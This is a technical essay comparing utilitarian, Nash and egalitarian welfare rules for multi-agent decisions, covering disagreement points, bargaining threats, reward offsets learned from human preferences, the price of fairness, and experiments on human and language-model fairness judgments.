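Suppose a program adds c to both agents' payoffs in the concert game and applies the rules to the raw results. A lottery that gives A probability p now yields (2 + c + 2p, 2 + c − p). Agent 2 still has the smaller payoff, and it still falls as p rises, so the egalitarian rule stays at B. The product is

(2 + c)² + (2 + c)p − 2p².

Its slope, (2 + c) − 4p, is zero at p = (2 + c)/4. For c between −2 and 2, this is the Nash choice.

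| Constant c | Payoffs at A | Payoffs at B | Egalitarian probability of A | Nash probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | (2, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | (3, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | (5, 2) | (3, 3) | 0 | 3/4 |
| 2 | (6, 3) | (4, 4) | 0 | 1 |

As c rises from −2 to 2, the Nash choice moves from the egalitarian outcome to the utilitarian one, A, and it stays there for any larger c.

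Something similar happens in other problems. As c falls, fewer and fewer outcomes leave every agent with a payoff of at least zero. The last to survive is the one with the highest minimum, so the product rule ends up at the egalitarian outcome. For large c, we can expand the logarithm of a payoff v:

log(c + v) = log c + v/c − v²/(2c²) + …

The first term is the same for every outcome. When c is much larger than the payoffs, the terms after v/c are tiny, so the sum of the logarithms ranks outcomes almost entirely by the sum of the payoffs. An extra unit then raises everyone's payoff by nearly the same percentage. For example, it would double a payoff of 1 and raise a payoff of 4 by a quarter, but after adding 1,000 to each, it raises both by about 0.1 percent. If two outcomes have the same total, the next term still ranks the more equal one higher.

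We therefore learn little from knowing that a program maximises "Nash welfare" over raw rewards unless we also know where the zero is set. Adding a suitable constant to the rewards can make the same formula behave like either the utilitarian or the egalitarian rule, the two that economists usually contrast with it.

### A constant for one agent

Now suppose the program adds 3 to agent 2's payoffs and leaves agent 1's unchanged. Outcome A becomes (4, 4) and B becomes (2, 5). The egalitarian rule switches from B to A, because A's minimum is 4 and B's is 2. The Nash rule switches from the fair coin to A, where the product is 16. Measured in its original payoffs, agent 2 now gets 1 under both rules, whereas before it got 2 under the egalitarian rule and 1.5 under the Nash rule. Adding the constant therefore leaves agent 2 worse off, as tripling its payoffs did under the egalitarian rule. The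 utilitarian rule selects A with or without the constant.

If the constant is b instead of 3, the egalitarian rule chooses A with probability b/3 for b between 0 and 3, and the Nash rule chooses it with probability (1 + b)/2 for b between −1 and 1. The Nash rule therefore chooses A with certainty at b = 1, while the egalitarian rule does so only at b = 3. Rescaling an agent's reward doesn't change the Nash rule's choice, but adding a constant can, and in this game the Nash rule is more sensitive to the constant than the egalitarian rule is.

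### Negative rewards

Many reward functions consist mostly of penalties, such as those for delays, collisions or energy use. The egalitarian formula still works with negative rewards, because −1 is larger than −3, but the Nash product can reverse the agents' preferences. If two agents both get −3, the product is 9, and if both get −1, it is 1. The product therefore ranks (−3, −3) above (−1, −1), although both agents prefer the second.

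Subtracting 5 from every payoff in the concert game changes outcome A to (−1, −4), with a product of 4, and B to (−3, −3), with a product of 9. If the agents go to different concerts, they get (−5, −5), with a product of 25. A program that maximised the raw product would therefore choose different concerts, even though that outcome is the worst for both agents.

With three agents, the error is different. The product of three negative numbers is negative, so (−1, −1, −1) correctly ranks above (−3, −3, −3). But (−1, −1, −4) has a product of −4 and (−2, −2, −2) has a product of −8, so the formula ranks the unequal division of the same total loss above the equal one.

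Taking logarithms at least exposes negative payoffs, because a negative number has no real logarithm. One quick fix is to raise every payoff below some small positive floor to that floor. Small improvements for the worst-off agents then don't increase the computed welfare unless they lift a payoff above the floor. Another fix is to add a constant large enough to make every payoff positive, but this pushes the choice towards the utilitarian one. Nash's restriction to outcomes without negative gains avoids both problems, but the designer then needs a disagreement point.

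### Candidates for the disagreement point

Bill and Jack's barter has an obvious disagreement point, but other problems usually have several candidates. The table applies some of them to the concert game.

| Disagreement point | Payoffs | Egalitarian probability of A | Nash probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No service: neither hears a concert | (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 |
| Default policy: each tosses its own coin | (1.5, 0.75) | 1/4 | 1/2 |
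| Payoff that each can guarantee itself | (1.33, 0.67) | 2/9 | 1/2 |
| Status quo: both already go to Stravinsky | (2, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| Status quo: both already go to Bach | (4, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The Nash choice is the same in the first three rows because their disagreement points lie on one line to (3, 1.5), the payoffs from the fair coin. Moving the disagreement point along that line toward (3, 1.5) shrinks both agents' gains from the coin by the same percentage, so the coin still gives the largest product of gains. The egalitarian choice would stay the same if both disagreement payoffs changed by the same amount.

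The designer can observe the status quo, which is an advantage of using it as the zero. Endriss suggests that if agents had very different payoffs before a deal, it may make more sense to judge the deal by their gains and losses than by their final payoffs. But any earlier injustice then carries over into the result. If the status quo is already Pareto optimal, as in the last two rows, neither rule can change anything.

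Setting the zero at *no service* suits problems in which a central operator allocates a physical resource, such as bandwidth or road space. Zero bandwidth is easy to define, but it may be disastrous for one user and only inconvenient for another.

A *default policy* is practical for trained agents because the designer can run it and record what each agent receives. But someone has to choose the default, and any agent that does well under it starts from a stronger position.

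The concert game has three *equilibria*, in which no agent could do better by changing its own policy alone. In one, both agents go to Bach, and in another, both go to Stravinsky. In the third, agent 1 chooses Bach with probability 2/3 and agent 2 chooses it with probability 1/3, which gives them expected payoffs of (4/3, 2/3). An equilibrium may seem the most realistic forecast of what happens without an agreement, but a designer would have to choose one of the three, and that choice could settle the whole dispute.

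The highest payoff an agent can *guarantee* itself is unique. Agent 1 can guarantee 4/3 by choosing Bach with probability 1/3, since it then averages 4/3 whatever agent 2 does. Agent 2 can guarantee 2/3 by choosing Bach with probability 2/3. The third equilibrium gives the agents these same payoffs, but they choose Bach with different probabilities there. The weakness of this benchmark is that it assumes the other agents do all they can to hurt the agent, even when this lowers their own payoffs.

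### A benchmark as an entitlement

Much can depend on this choice, as the limits that grid operators place on solar power show. In *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026) examined several rules that engineers had proposed for dividing scarce grid capacity among households. The rules looked unrelated, but each is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution with a particular pair of reference points. One is a *fallback*, which serves as the disagreement point, and the other is the most each household could claim if it did not have to share the grid.

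Suppose two households can each generate 10 kilowatts. The first uses 2 kilowatts at home and the second uses 6. The grid can accept 6 kilowatts of exports in total, so together they may generate up to 14 kilowatts.

If we measure gains in kilowatts and the fallback is no generation, the egalitarian and Nash rules both have each household generate 7, so the first household exports 5 and the second exports 1. If the fallback is instead that each household covers its own use, both rules divide the exports equally, at 3 kilowatts each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the same result as these rules under the first fallback. Under the second, it divides exports in proportion to spare capacity, which is 8 and 4 kilowatts, so the households export 4 and 2.

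The egalitarian and Nash rules give the same result in both cases, so only the fallback determines whether the second household exports 1 kilowatt or 3. Matt and colleagues interpret the fallback as the level of generation that an operator can promise a household whatever its neighbours request. On that reading, choosing a fallback means deciding what each household is entitled to, and the operator should defend the choice on those grounds. The first household could argue that power used at home shouldn't count as a use of the shared grid. The second could reply that it has a right to run its own appliances on its own panels, whether or not its neighbours want to sell power.

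### When agents can choose their threats

In his 1953 paper, Nash let the bargainers set the disagreement point themselves. Each player first chooses a threat, a policy it will follow if the talks fail. The players then learn each other's threats and play Nash's demand game. If their demands are incompatible, they must carry out their threats.

The players reach the Nash solution for the disagreement point their threats would produce, so each chooses its threat to move that point in its own favour. Along the Pareto-optimal boundary, one player can gain only if the other loses. The choice of threats is therefore a game of pure conflict, and Nash proved that each player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium.

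In the concert game, the edge from B to A contains the points where u₁ + 2u₂ = 6. Maximising the product of gains on that edge gives agent 1

3 + (d₁ − 2d₂)/2,

as long as this number lies between 2 and 4. Agent 1 wants a threat that makes d₁ − 2d₂ large, and agent 2 wants one that makes it small. The difference is 2 if both go to Bach, −2 if both go to Stravinsky and 0 if they go to different concerts. Agent 1 does best to threaten to go to Bach whatever happens, and agent 2 to threaten the same with Stravinsky. Together these threats produce a mismatch, so the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the agents settle on the fair coin.

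Agent 1 might also have a third option, ruining the evening for both agents, which gives payoffs of (−1, −2) whatever agent 2 does. For this threat, d₁ − 2d₂ is 3, and the formula gives 4.5, which is more than agent 1 can get. The Nash solution therefore moves all the way to A. Agent 2's payoff falls from 1.5 to 1, even though agent 1 does not carry out the threat.

The threat works only if agent 1 would have to carry it out. If the talks failed, ruining the evening would leave agent 1 worse off, so without a binding commitment agent 2 could ignore the threat. Nash assumed that the players could make such commitments. The bargaining models of Rubinstein and his colleagues exclude such threats.

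Many people consider the result unfair. It rewards whichever agent can harm the others most while losing the least itself, which gives every agent a reason to acquire that ability.

Equal gains do not avoid the problem. On the same edge, the egalitarian rule gives agent 1

2 + (2/3)(d₁ − d₂),

again between 2 and 4. Without the new option, agent 1 gets 2. With it, d₁ − d₂ is 1 and agent 1 gets about 2.67, which means a lottery that gives A a probability of 1/3. Agent 2's payoff falls from 2 to about 1.67.

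The two rules differ only in which threats help the agent making them. Under the egalitarian rule, a threat helps if the other agent would lose more units than the agent making it would. Under the Nash rule, a small threat helps if the other agent would lose a larger share of what it stands to gain. Suppose that ruining the evening gave (−1, −1) instead. The egalitarian rule would still choose B, because both agents would lose the same amount. The Nash rule would choose A with probability 3/4, because agent 2 stands to gain only half as much from the fair coin as agent 1 does, so a loss of one unit is a larger share of agent 2's gain. The difference disappears if the agents can pay each other and we measure their payoffs in money. With a total of S to share, both rules then give agent 1 (S + d₁ − d₂)/2.

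Setting the disagreement point at the payoffs that agents can guarantee themselves makes matters worse. Agent 1's option to ruin the evening lowers agent 2's guaranteed payoff from 2/3 to −2, while agent 1's own stays at 4/3, because the calculation ignores the harm agent 1 would do to itself. With (4/3, −2) as the disagreement point, both rules select A. Using the payoffs from an equilibrium protects agent 2 better. Ruining the evening always leaves agent 1 with less than it could get otherwise, so no equilibrium includes it. However, agent 1 could get around this protection by falsely reporting that it enjoys ruined evenings.

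A benchmark that the designer fixes without regard to threats, such as no service or a default policy, removes the incentive to make them. This is reasonable for an arbitrator who can impose a decision, because the arbitrator does not have to favor the more dangerous party. It is less reliable when the agents can reject the decision and carry out their threats. Nash's model may then describe the result correctly, even if that result is unfair. The utilitarian rule uses no disagreement point, but it may leave an agent with less than it would get by refusing to cooperate.

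### Rewards learned from human preferences

Developers of language models often can't write down a reward function, so they fit one to people's choices. A person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. In the usual model, the probability that the person prefers answer a to answer b is

1/(1 + e^−(R(a) − R(b))),

where R is the person's unknown reward. Only the difference between the two rewards appears in the formula. If we add 100 to every reward, or −100, the person makes the same choices with the same probabilities. No number of comparisons can therefore reveal where the zero lies. Because both answers respond to the same question, there could even be a different offset for every question.

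The model does fix a unit, since a difference of 1 in reward between two answers means that the person chooses the better one about 73 percent of the time. This unit measures how consistently a person chooses, which may not reflect how much they care.

With a single person, the missing zero is harmless because adding the same constant to every answer's reward never changes which answer has the highest reward. It becomes a problem when a developer learns a separate reward for each of several parties and combines them by the product or the minimum. Zhong, Deng and colleagues study this case in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) and propose an algorithm with guarantees for several welfare functions.

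In the original version of the paper, each party's zero is its lowest reward among the actions available in the situation. The algorithm subtracts this from the party's other rewards before multiplying, so the unknown offsets cancel. Zhong and colleagues also mention using the reward each party would get from some reference policy. They criticise an experiment by Bakker and colleagues (2022) for ignoring the choice of zero. That experiment found that the utilitarian, Nash and leximin rules gave people similar results.

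Taking the lowest reward as zero has two drawbacks. First, to estimate the gains, the developer needs good information about the actions each party likes least as well as the best ones, while the utilitarian rule needs information only about the best ones. A language model can produce almost any text, so each party's least favourite answer may be so strange that nobody has collected opinions about it. Second, a bad option can affect the choice even if nobody would select it. Suppose the concert game gained a third concert, which would give agent 1 a payoff of 0 and agent 2 a payoff of −6. Agent 2's zero would fall to −6, which is equivalent to adding 6 to its payoffs at A and B, and the egalitarian and Nash rules would both switch to A.

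A 2026 revision instead adds the same constant C₀ to every party's reward and requires C₀ to exceed the largest absolute value a reward can have, which keeps every value positive. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that different values of C₀ can lead to different policies. In the concert game, where the largest payoff is 4, any C₀ that meets this requirement would make the Nash rule choose A with certainty, as the utilitarian rule does. Choosing an even larger C₀ to be safe would bring the Nash rule closer to the utilitarian one in other problems too.

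Developers can avoid an arbitrary constant by including the benchmark in the comparisons. If people sometimes choose between an answer and no answer, the data determine how much better or worse each answer is for them than no answer, and those differences are gains in Nash's sense. Developers still have to decide whether no answer is the right benchmark. For a question about medication, some people might say the fair comparison is with a pharmacist's advice.

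## How much one agent may lose so that another gains

Even if a designer has set the units and zeros so that a payoff of 5 means the same for every agent, the two rules still differ on when a gain to one agent justifies a loss to another.

### Two hard comparisons

Under the utilitarian rule, a gain to one agent makes up for a loss of the same number of units to another. Under the Nash rule, the gain needed depends on the percentage lost. A 1 percent loss to one agent requires a gain of just over 1 percent to another, a 10 percent loss requires a gain of about 11 percent, and a 90 percent loss requires a tenfold increase. Under the egalitarian rule, no gain to a better-off agent can make up for a loss to the worst-off one.

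The table applies the three rules to two choices and marks the preferred outcome in bold.

| Choice | Sum | Product | Smallest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) or (0.99, 1000) | 2 or **1000.99** | 1 or **990** | **1** or 0.99 |
| (5, 5) or (0.5, 60) | 10 or **60.5** | 25 or **30** | **5** or 0.5 |

Critics of the egalitarian rule point to cases like the first, where it rules out taking 1 percent from one agent even though this would multiply the other's payoff by a thousand. Leximin gives the same result. An egalitarian can reply that such cases are rare where agents can compensate each other. If agent 2 could give agent 1 0.02 of its 1000 units, agent 1 would end up with 1.01, and the outcome would rank higher under the egalitarian rule. But agents can't transfer many benefits, such as years of life.

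The second choice shows a drawback of the Nash rule, which cuts agent 1's payoff by 90 percent because agent 2's becomes twelve times as large. If the payoffs are days of food, agent 1 goes from five days' supply to half a day's. The rule allows any loss that leaves agent 1 above zero, provided agent 2 gains enough. It would cut agent 1's payoff to 0.005 if agent 2 then got more than 5,000. Small gains to many agents can also outweigh a large loss to one. The Nash rule would halve one agent's payoff to give 70 others 1 percent more each, since 1.01⁷⁰ is slightly more than 2.

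A defender of the Nash rule might say that days of food are the wrong measure. If running out of food is a catastrophe, the payoff for half a day's supply should be much closer to zero than 0.5 is, and the product would then favour (5, 5). This is a fair point, but it moves the difficult judgment into the choice of payoffs, where it is harder to see.

Utilitarians object that the Nash rule protects the worst-off too much. It ranks (1, 100) above (0.1, 900) because the products are 100 and 90, so a loss of 0.9 units to one agent outweighs a gain of 800 to the other.

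### The power-mean family

The three rules belong to a family in which a single number sets the exchange rate between agents. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, use this family to define objectives for agents that serve several users. For positive payoffs, the *power mean* with exponent q is

((u₁^q + … + uₙ^q)/n)^(1/q).

When q = 1, the power mean is the average payoff, which gives the utilitarian ranking. As q approaches 0, it approaches the nth root of the product of the n payoffs, which gives the Nash ranking. As q approaches minus infinity, it approaches the smallest payoff.

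Network engineers call the same family *alpha-fairness* and write α for 1 − q. They maximise the sum of uᵢ^(1−α)/(1 − α), or the sum of logarithms when α is 1. The utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian rules correspond to α equal to 0, 1 and infinity. When α is above 1, uᵢ^(1−α) falls as the payoff rises, but dividing by 1 − α, which is negative, makes each term increase with the payoff.

Suppose agent 2 has r times agent 1's payoff. At the margin, one unit for agent 1 counts as much as r^(1−q) units for agent 2. When r is 10, that is 1 unit under the utilitarian rule (q = 1), 10 units under the Nash rule (q = 0) and 100 units when q is −1.

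In the concert game, raising the probability p of outcome A gives agent 1 two units for every unit that agent 2 loses. The best lottery is therefore the one at which a unit for agent 2 counts exactly twice as much as a unit for agent 1:

((2 + 2p)/(2 − p))^(1−q) = 2.

When q is −1, agent 1's payoff must be √2 times agent 2's, which gives p = (2√2 − 2)/(2 + √2), or about 0.24.

| Exponent q | Probability of A | Expected payoffs |
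|---|---|---|
| 1 (utilitarian) | 1 | (4, 1) |
| 1/2 | 1 | (4, 1) |
| 0 (Nash) | 0.50 | (3, 1.5) |
| −1 | 0.24 | (2.49, 1.76) |
| −3 | 0.12 | (2.24, 1.88) |
| Minus infinity (egalitarian) | 0 | (2, 2) |

A designer who dislikes both the egalitarian answer to the first hard comparison and the Nash answer to the second can avoid both by choosing an exponent between about −68 and −0.04. Any exponent in this range ranks (0.99, 1000) above (1, 1) and (5, 5) above (0.5, 60).

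Negative exponents also limit how much one agent can lose for another's gain, while the Nash rule does not. Suppose two agents have equal payoffs and q is −1. Halving one agent's payoff doubles its reciprocal, which then equals the original sum of both reciprocals, so no finite gain to the other agent can make up for the loss. With q = −3, the limit from an equal start is a loss of about 21 percent. The limit is looser in larger groups. With q = −1 and ten agents who start equal, large enough gains to the other nine can justify any loss of less than 90 percent to one.

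### The axioms behind the family

With at least three agents and all payoffs positive, a ranking that meets five conditions must be given by a power mean. Three of the conditions are familiar: outcomes that are better for everyone rank higher, it doesn't matter which agent gets which payoff, and the ranking is continuous. The other two appear in Endriss's list of axioms. *Separability*, from d'Aspremont and Gevers, means that agents who are indifferent between two outcomes do not affect how those outcomes are ranked. *Independence of the common scale* means that multiplying everyone's payoffs by the same positive constant leaves the ranking unchanged.

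If the ranking is smooth, we can see why by looking at exchange rates. By separability, the rate between two agents depends only on their own two payoffs. By independence of the common scale, it depends only on the ratio r between those payoffs, so we can write it as R(r). Now suppose agent 2 has r times agent 1's payoff and agent 3 has s times agent 2's. Trading units between agents 1 and 3 directly must give the same rate as trading through agent 2, so

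R(rs) = R(r) × R(s).

The only continuous functions with this property are powers of r. Writing the power as 1 − q gives the power-mean family.

In Fan and colleagues' version of the *Pigou–Dalton principle*, moving some payoff from a better-off agent to a worse-off one must raise welfare if the recipient remains worse off than the donor. This further condition requires q to be below 1. The weaker equity condition that Hall and colleagues used also allows q = 1, the utilitarian rule.

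If the rule must also not depend on the scale of each agent's numbers, only the Nash rule remains. If we triple one agent's numbers, each old unit becomes three new ones, and each new unit counts 3^(q−1) times as much as an old one did. The old unit's weight is therefore multiplied by 3^q, so it stays the same only if q is 0, which gives the Nash rule.

The egalitarian rule is a limit of this family, but it violates separability, one of the five conditions. It ranks the lists (1, 7, 8) and (1, 3, 5) equally, but when Endriss adds 10 to the first agent's payoff in both, it ranks the first list higher. The first agent's payoff is the same in both lists before and after the change, yet its size determines whether the other two agents' payoffs affect the ranking. Leximin satisfies separability but is not continuous.

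### Weights that depend on rank

*Generalised Gini welfare* favours worse-off agents in a different way. It sorts the payoffs from smallest to largest, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

w₁ × (smallest payoff) + w₂ × (second smallest) + … + wₙ × (largest).

The weights are never negative and never increase from the worst-off agent to the best-off, so a unit of payoff counts at least as much for a worse-off agent as for a better-off one. Equal weights give the utilitarian rule, and putting all the weight on the smallest payoff gives the egalitarian rule. With weights of 1, α, α² and so on, the ranking of outcomes approaches leximin as α approaches zero.

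The exchange rate depends only on which agent is worse off, whereas in the power-mean family it depends on how much worse off that agent is. With weights of 2 and 1, a unit for the worse-off agent counts as much as two units for the other, whether the other has slightly more or a thousand times more. In the concert game, agent 2 is never better off than agent 1, so the exchange rate stays the same as p rises. The mix of average and smallest payoff discussed earlier is a rule of this kind, so it selects either A or B and allows a lottery between them only when they tie.

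This rule has a practical advantage when it is unclear which payoff should count as zero. Adding the same constant to everyone's payoff raises the welfare of every outcome by the same amount, so the ranking of outcomes doesn't change. The rule can therefore also handle negative payoffs. Among the power means with finite exponents, only the utilitarian rule always keeps the same ranking when a constant is added.

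A drawback of rank weights is that they lose separability, so the choice between two outcomes can depend on the payoff of an agent whom the choice doesn't affect. Suppose three agents have rank weights of 3, 2 and 1, with the largest weight going to the worst-off, and agents 1 and 2 face a choice between (1, 20) and (5, 13). If agent 3 has 0 in both cases, the scores are 22 and 23, so (5, 13) ranks higher. If agent 3 has 100 in both cases, the scores are 143 and 141, so (1, 20) ranks higher. Agent 3's payoff changes the other agents' ranks, and therefore how much one's loss counts against the other's gain.

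Generalised Gini welfare also sets no limit on how much one agent may lose so that another gains, unless all the weight is on the worst-off. With 90 percent of the weight on the worse-off agent, it still ranks (0.5, 60) above (5, 5), by 6.45 to 5.

### How much total payoff the fair rules can give up

Protecting the worst-off may lower the total. Farias, Trichakis and Bertsimas (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, measured this cost as the percentage by which the total under a fair rule falls short of the largest possible total. Their simplest results assume that the feasible set is convex and compact, that payoffs start from zero, and that every agent has the same maximum payoff. For n agents, the loss is then at most

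- 1 − (2√n − 1)/n under the Nash rule
- 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² under the egalitarian rule.

*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) shows that the Nash bound is exact only when n is a perfect square, and gives the worst case for other values of n. The egalitarian bound is exact for every n.

| Largest possible loss of total payoff | 2 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, 2011 bound | 8.6% | 46.8% | 81% |
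| Nash, exact | 6.7% | 46.7% | 81% |
| Egalitarian | 11.1% | 66.9% | 96.1% |

Large losses in total payoff occur when some agents need much more of the resource than others for the same payoff. Suppose ten users share one unit of bandwidth and no user's payoff can exceed 1. Five users need 0.1 units of bandwidth for each unit of payoff, and the other five need 1 unit. The egalitarian rule gives everyone about 0.18, for a total of 1.82. The largest possible total is 5.5, so the loss is 66.9 percent, the worst case in the table. The Nash rule gives 1 to each user in the first group and 0.1 to each user in the second. Its total is also 5.5, so there is no loss.

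When ten users share one unit of bandwidth, the Nash rule does worst if three of them need a third of a unit per unit of utility and the other seven need a whole unit. The utilitarian rule gives all the bandwidth to the first three, for a total utility of 3, the largest possible. The Nash rule gives those three a utility of 0.3 each and the others 0.1 each, for a total of 1.6. The egalitarian total is 1.25.

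The losses can be larger if the agents' maximum payoffs differ, and according to *Tight Bounds*, they are greatest when one agent's maximum is far above everyone else's. For the two drivers who valued a place in the fast lane at 100 and 1, the Nash rule assigns the place by a fair coin toss, so the expected total is 50.5 instead of the possible 100. With two agents, the loss under the Nash rule approaches 50 percent as the smaller maximum becomes negligible compared with the larger.

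The concert game also exceeds the bounds in the table. Its largest total payoff is 5, so the Nash lottery loses 10 percent and the egalitarian choice loses 20 percent. But if we divide each agent's payoffs by its maximum, every lottery between A and B has a total of 1.5, so neither choice loses anything. These percentages, like the price of anarchy, are therefore informative only when payoffs share a meaningful unit, such as the quality-adjusted life-years that researchers use to compare policies for allocating donor kidneys.

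These figures are worst cases, and actual losses may be much smaller. They also measure only the loss of total payoff. In the example with three cheap users, the utilitarian rule loses no total payoff but leaves seven people with nothing.

### What people choose

In *On Dividing Justly* (1984), Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel asked respondents to divide a shipment of grapefruit and avocados fairly between two people. Both people needed a vitamin in the fruit, but they differed in how much of it their bodies could extract from each kind. Most respondents chose the division that gave both people the same amount of the vitamin. This is direct evidence for the egalitarian rule over the Nash rule, because the division with the largest product would have given one person more of the vitamin than the other.

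When Yaari and Bar-Hillel described the differences as matters of taste instead of need, support for equal benefits fell sharply. The same division gives both the largest product and the largest total in that problem, so the respondents who abandoned equality may have favoured either rule. The contrast suggests that the rate at which people accept one agent's loss for another's gain depends on what the payoffs represent as well as on their size.

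A more recent experiment compared the Nash product with the sum. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people in the United States to choose the best compromise among three health proposals that affected three equally large groups. The benefits were shorter waits, less travel, cheaper visits or longer lives. Each of the four conditions had 102 participants. One presented only numbers, and the others added a chart whose areas represented the sums, a chart whose volumes represented the products, or both.

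In the main set of scenarios, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101 units. When one proposal had the highest product of benefits and another had the highest sum, participants without charts chose the highest-product proposal in 116 of 216 responses (54 percent) and the highest-sum proposal in 37 (17 percent). Participants with charts chose the highest-product proposal more often, in 67 to 76 percent of responses, even when the only chart showed the sums.

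The participants seem to have found the numbers difficult without help. When both rules favoured the same proposal, they chose it in only 42 percent of responses without charts, not far above the third expected from guessing. The sample was also selective, since only 646 of the 3,239 people who took a chart-reading test passed.

These results are evidence against the utilitarian rule, but they can't distinguish the Nash rule from the egalitarian one. With benefits of 1, 51 and 101, the product and the sum conflict only when one proposal gives every group 51 and another gives two groups 101 and the third group 1. The equal proposal has the smaller sum (153 versus 203) but the larger product (132,651 versus 10,201). It also has the larger minimum. Leximin and the product rank every possible list of these benefits in the same order.

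Moore and colleagues also directly compared the product with the smallest payoff and report a strong preference for the product. Only their second set of scenarios, with benefits drawn at random between 1 and 101, can support this claim, because the two rules conflict only there. In an earlier experiment by Justin Bruner, which they review, people preferred the largest total to the largest minimum, but the experiment did not test the Nash rule.

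The experiment also tested a rule that takes the average benefit and subtracts a penalty for differences between groups, with the size of the penalty set by a parameter α. For three equal groups, this rule weights the payoffs, from smallest to largest, by (1 + α)/3, (1 − α)/3 and (1 − 3α)/3. It is therefore a generalised Gini rule as long as α is at most 1/3. Participants preferred the Nash product wherever the two rules disagreed, but the rules never disagreed when α was 0.2 or 0.3. When α is 0.4 or more, the best-off group has a negative weight, so its gains lower the score. The experiment is therefore not evidence against generalised Gini welfare with moderate weights.

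Conflicts between the product and the sum may be uncommon in practice. Moore and colleagues looked for them in three existing datasets of moral judgments. They found 89 in 12,600 cases from the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car should save, and 3 in 291 cases from a dataset of social judgments. In the third dataset they found 1,521 in 98,694 cases, which is 1.5 percent, though they report it as 15 percent.

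The same study gave the scenarios to language models. Without a description of either rule, GPT-4 chose the proposal favoured by the product in 63 of 72 responses and the one favoured by the sum in none, a stronger tendency than people showed. Something other than either rule probably guided its choices, because when both rules favoured the same proposal, GPT-4 chose it in only 16 of 40 responses. Poor arithmetic doesn't fully explain this result, since the model could work out products and sums when Moore and colleagues asked for them.

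In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), Hadi Hosseini and Samarth Khanna tested several language models, all from 2024 or earlier, on division problems. They found that the models' divisions often differed from those people prefer, and that the models failed to use money to reduce inequality. Some did better when choosing from a list of divisions than when proposing their own.

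## Whether to judge expected or realised payoffs

In the concert game, the Nash rule chooses a fair coin, which gives the agents expected payoffs of (3, 1.5), with a product of 4.5. Once the coin has landed, the agents receive either (4, 1) or (2, 2), and the product is 4 in both cases. If we calculate the welfare of each possible result and then take the average, the coin is therefore no better than A or B alone. Economists call a judgment of expected payoffs *ex ante* and a judgment of realised payoffs *ex post*.

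### Two scores for one lottery

The utilitarian rule gives the same answer either way, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The egalitarian and Nash rules are not linear, so it matters whether we average before or after applying them. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two agents gets an indivisible prize, worth 1 to either of them. Each agent's expected payoff is 0.5, so the smallest expected payoff is 0.5 and the product is 0.25. But one agent always ends up with nothing, so the smallest realised payoff and the realised product are both 0.

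If we average realised welfare, a lottery's score is a weighted average of its outcomes' scores, so it can never exceed the highest of those scores. In the concert game, every lottery between A and B ties under the Nash rule, and the egalitarian rule still chooses B. If A is instead (4, 3) and B is (2, 6), the egalitarian rule no longer mixes the two but chooses A for certain, because the smallest payoff is 3 at A and 2 at B.

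Realised Nash welfare also depends on which formula we use. The product, its square root and the sum of the logarithms all rank outcomes in the same order when there is no uncertainty, but their averages can disagree. Suppose we compare a certain payoff of (2, 2) with a fair coin flip between (1, 1) and (3, 3). The average product is higher for the coin flip, at 5 against 4. The average square root is 2 in both cases, and the average sum of logarithms is higher for the certain payoff, at log 4 against log 3. Each agent's expected payoff is 2 either way, so a designer who picks one of these formulas also picks an attitude to risk for the agents. Hall and colleagues point out that the product and the logarithms can also lead to different decisions when a designer adds up welfare over time.

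### Diamond's objection

Judged ex post, tossing a coin for the prize is no better than giving it to agent 1. The economist Peter Diamond objected to this conclusion in 1967, in a reply to Harsanyi, who had assumed that society should choose between lotteries by the same axioms as a rational individual. Under those axioms, if society is indifferent about which of two people gets the prize, it must also be indifferent between a coin toss and giving the prize to the first person outright. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the second person a chance. His objection to Harsanyi's utilitarianism applies equally to egalitarian and Nash welfare averaged over realised payoffs. Both rules rank the coin toss higher when applied to expected payoffs.

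Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, defends the axioms. If an arbitrator values agent 1 getting the item at u(a₁) and agent 2 getting it at u(a₂), then tossing a fair coin for it is worth ½u(a₁) + ½u(a₂), which can't exceed both values. An arbitrator who strictly prefers the toss to both outcomes, as the Nash rule requires, therefore violates the axioms.

Peitler suggests that the toss appeals to us partly for other reasons. People may resent losing a public toss less than having someone decide against them, in which case the toss changes their payoffs. A toss is also an obvious way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from favouring one side. To set these reasons aside, he asks us to imagine an unbiased arbitrator who tosses the coin in secret. A defender of Diamond can answer that even a secret toss gives agent 2 an even chance of the prize, which agent 2 would prefer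 to no chance at all.

A problem also arises after the toss. If agent 1 wins, the arbitrator still has one prize and two agents, so under a rule based only on expected future payoffs, the arbitrator should toss again. To avoid tossing forever, the arbitrator must take into account that agent 2 has already had its chance. Diamond's supporters can accept this, since they already believe that the process matters as well as the result.

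Ex post judgment also has a serious difficulty, because it can favour a policy that every agent likes less. In an example from Fan and colleagues, one policy gives the prize to either agent with equal probability, and another gives both agents slightly less than 0.5 for certain. If the certain payoff is 0.45, both agents prefer the random policy, which has an expected payoff of 0.5 for each of them. But the average smallest payoff is 0.45 under the certain policy and 0 under the random one, so the egalitarian rule applied ex post favours the certain policy, as does the Nash rule.

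Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish two versions of the Pareto principle. Under the ex ante version, society should respect preferences that everyone shares before the uncertainty is resolved, and the ex post version applies to their preferences afterwards. Fan and colleagues give up the ex ante version because they don't want to count a policy as fair if it is unfair in every run and equal only on average.

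Neither approach captures everything people care about. In the last option in the table, a coin flip decides whether both agents get a prize or neither does.

| Option | Expected payoffs | Smallest expected payoff | Average smallest realised payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 gets the prize | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| A coin decides who gets it | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| A coin decides whether both get one or neither does | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

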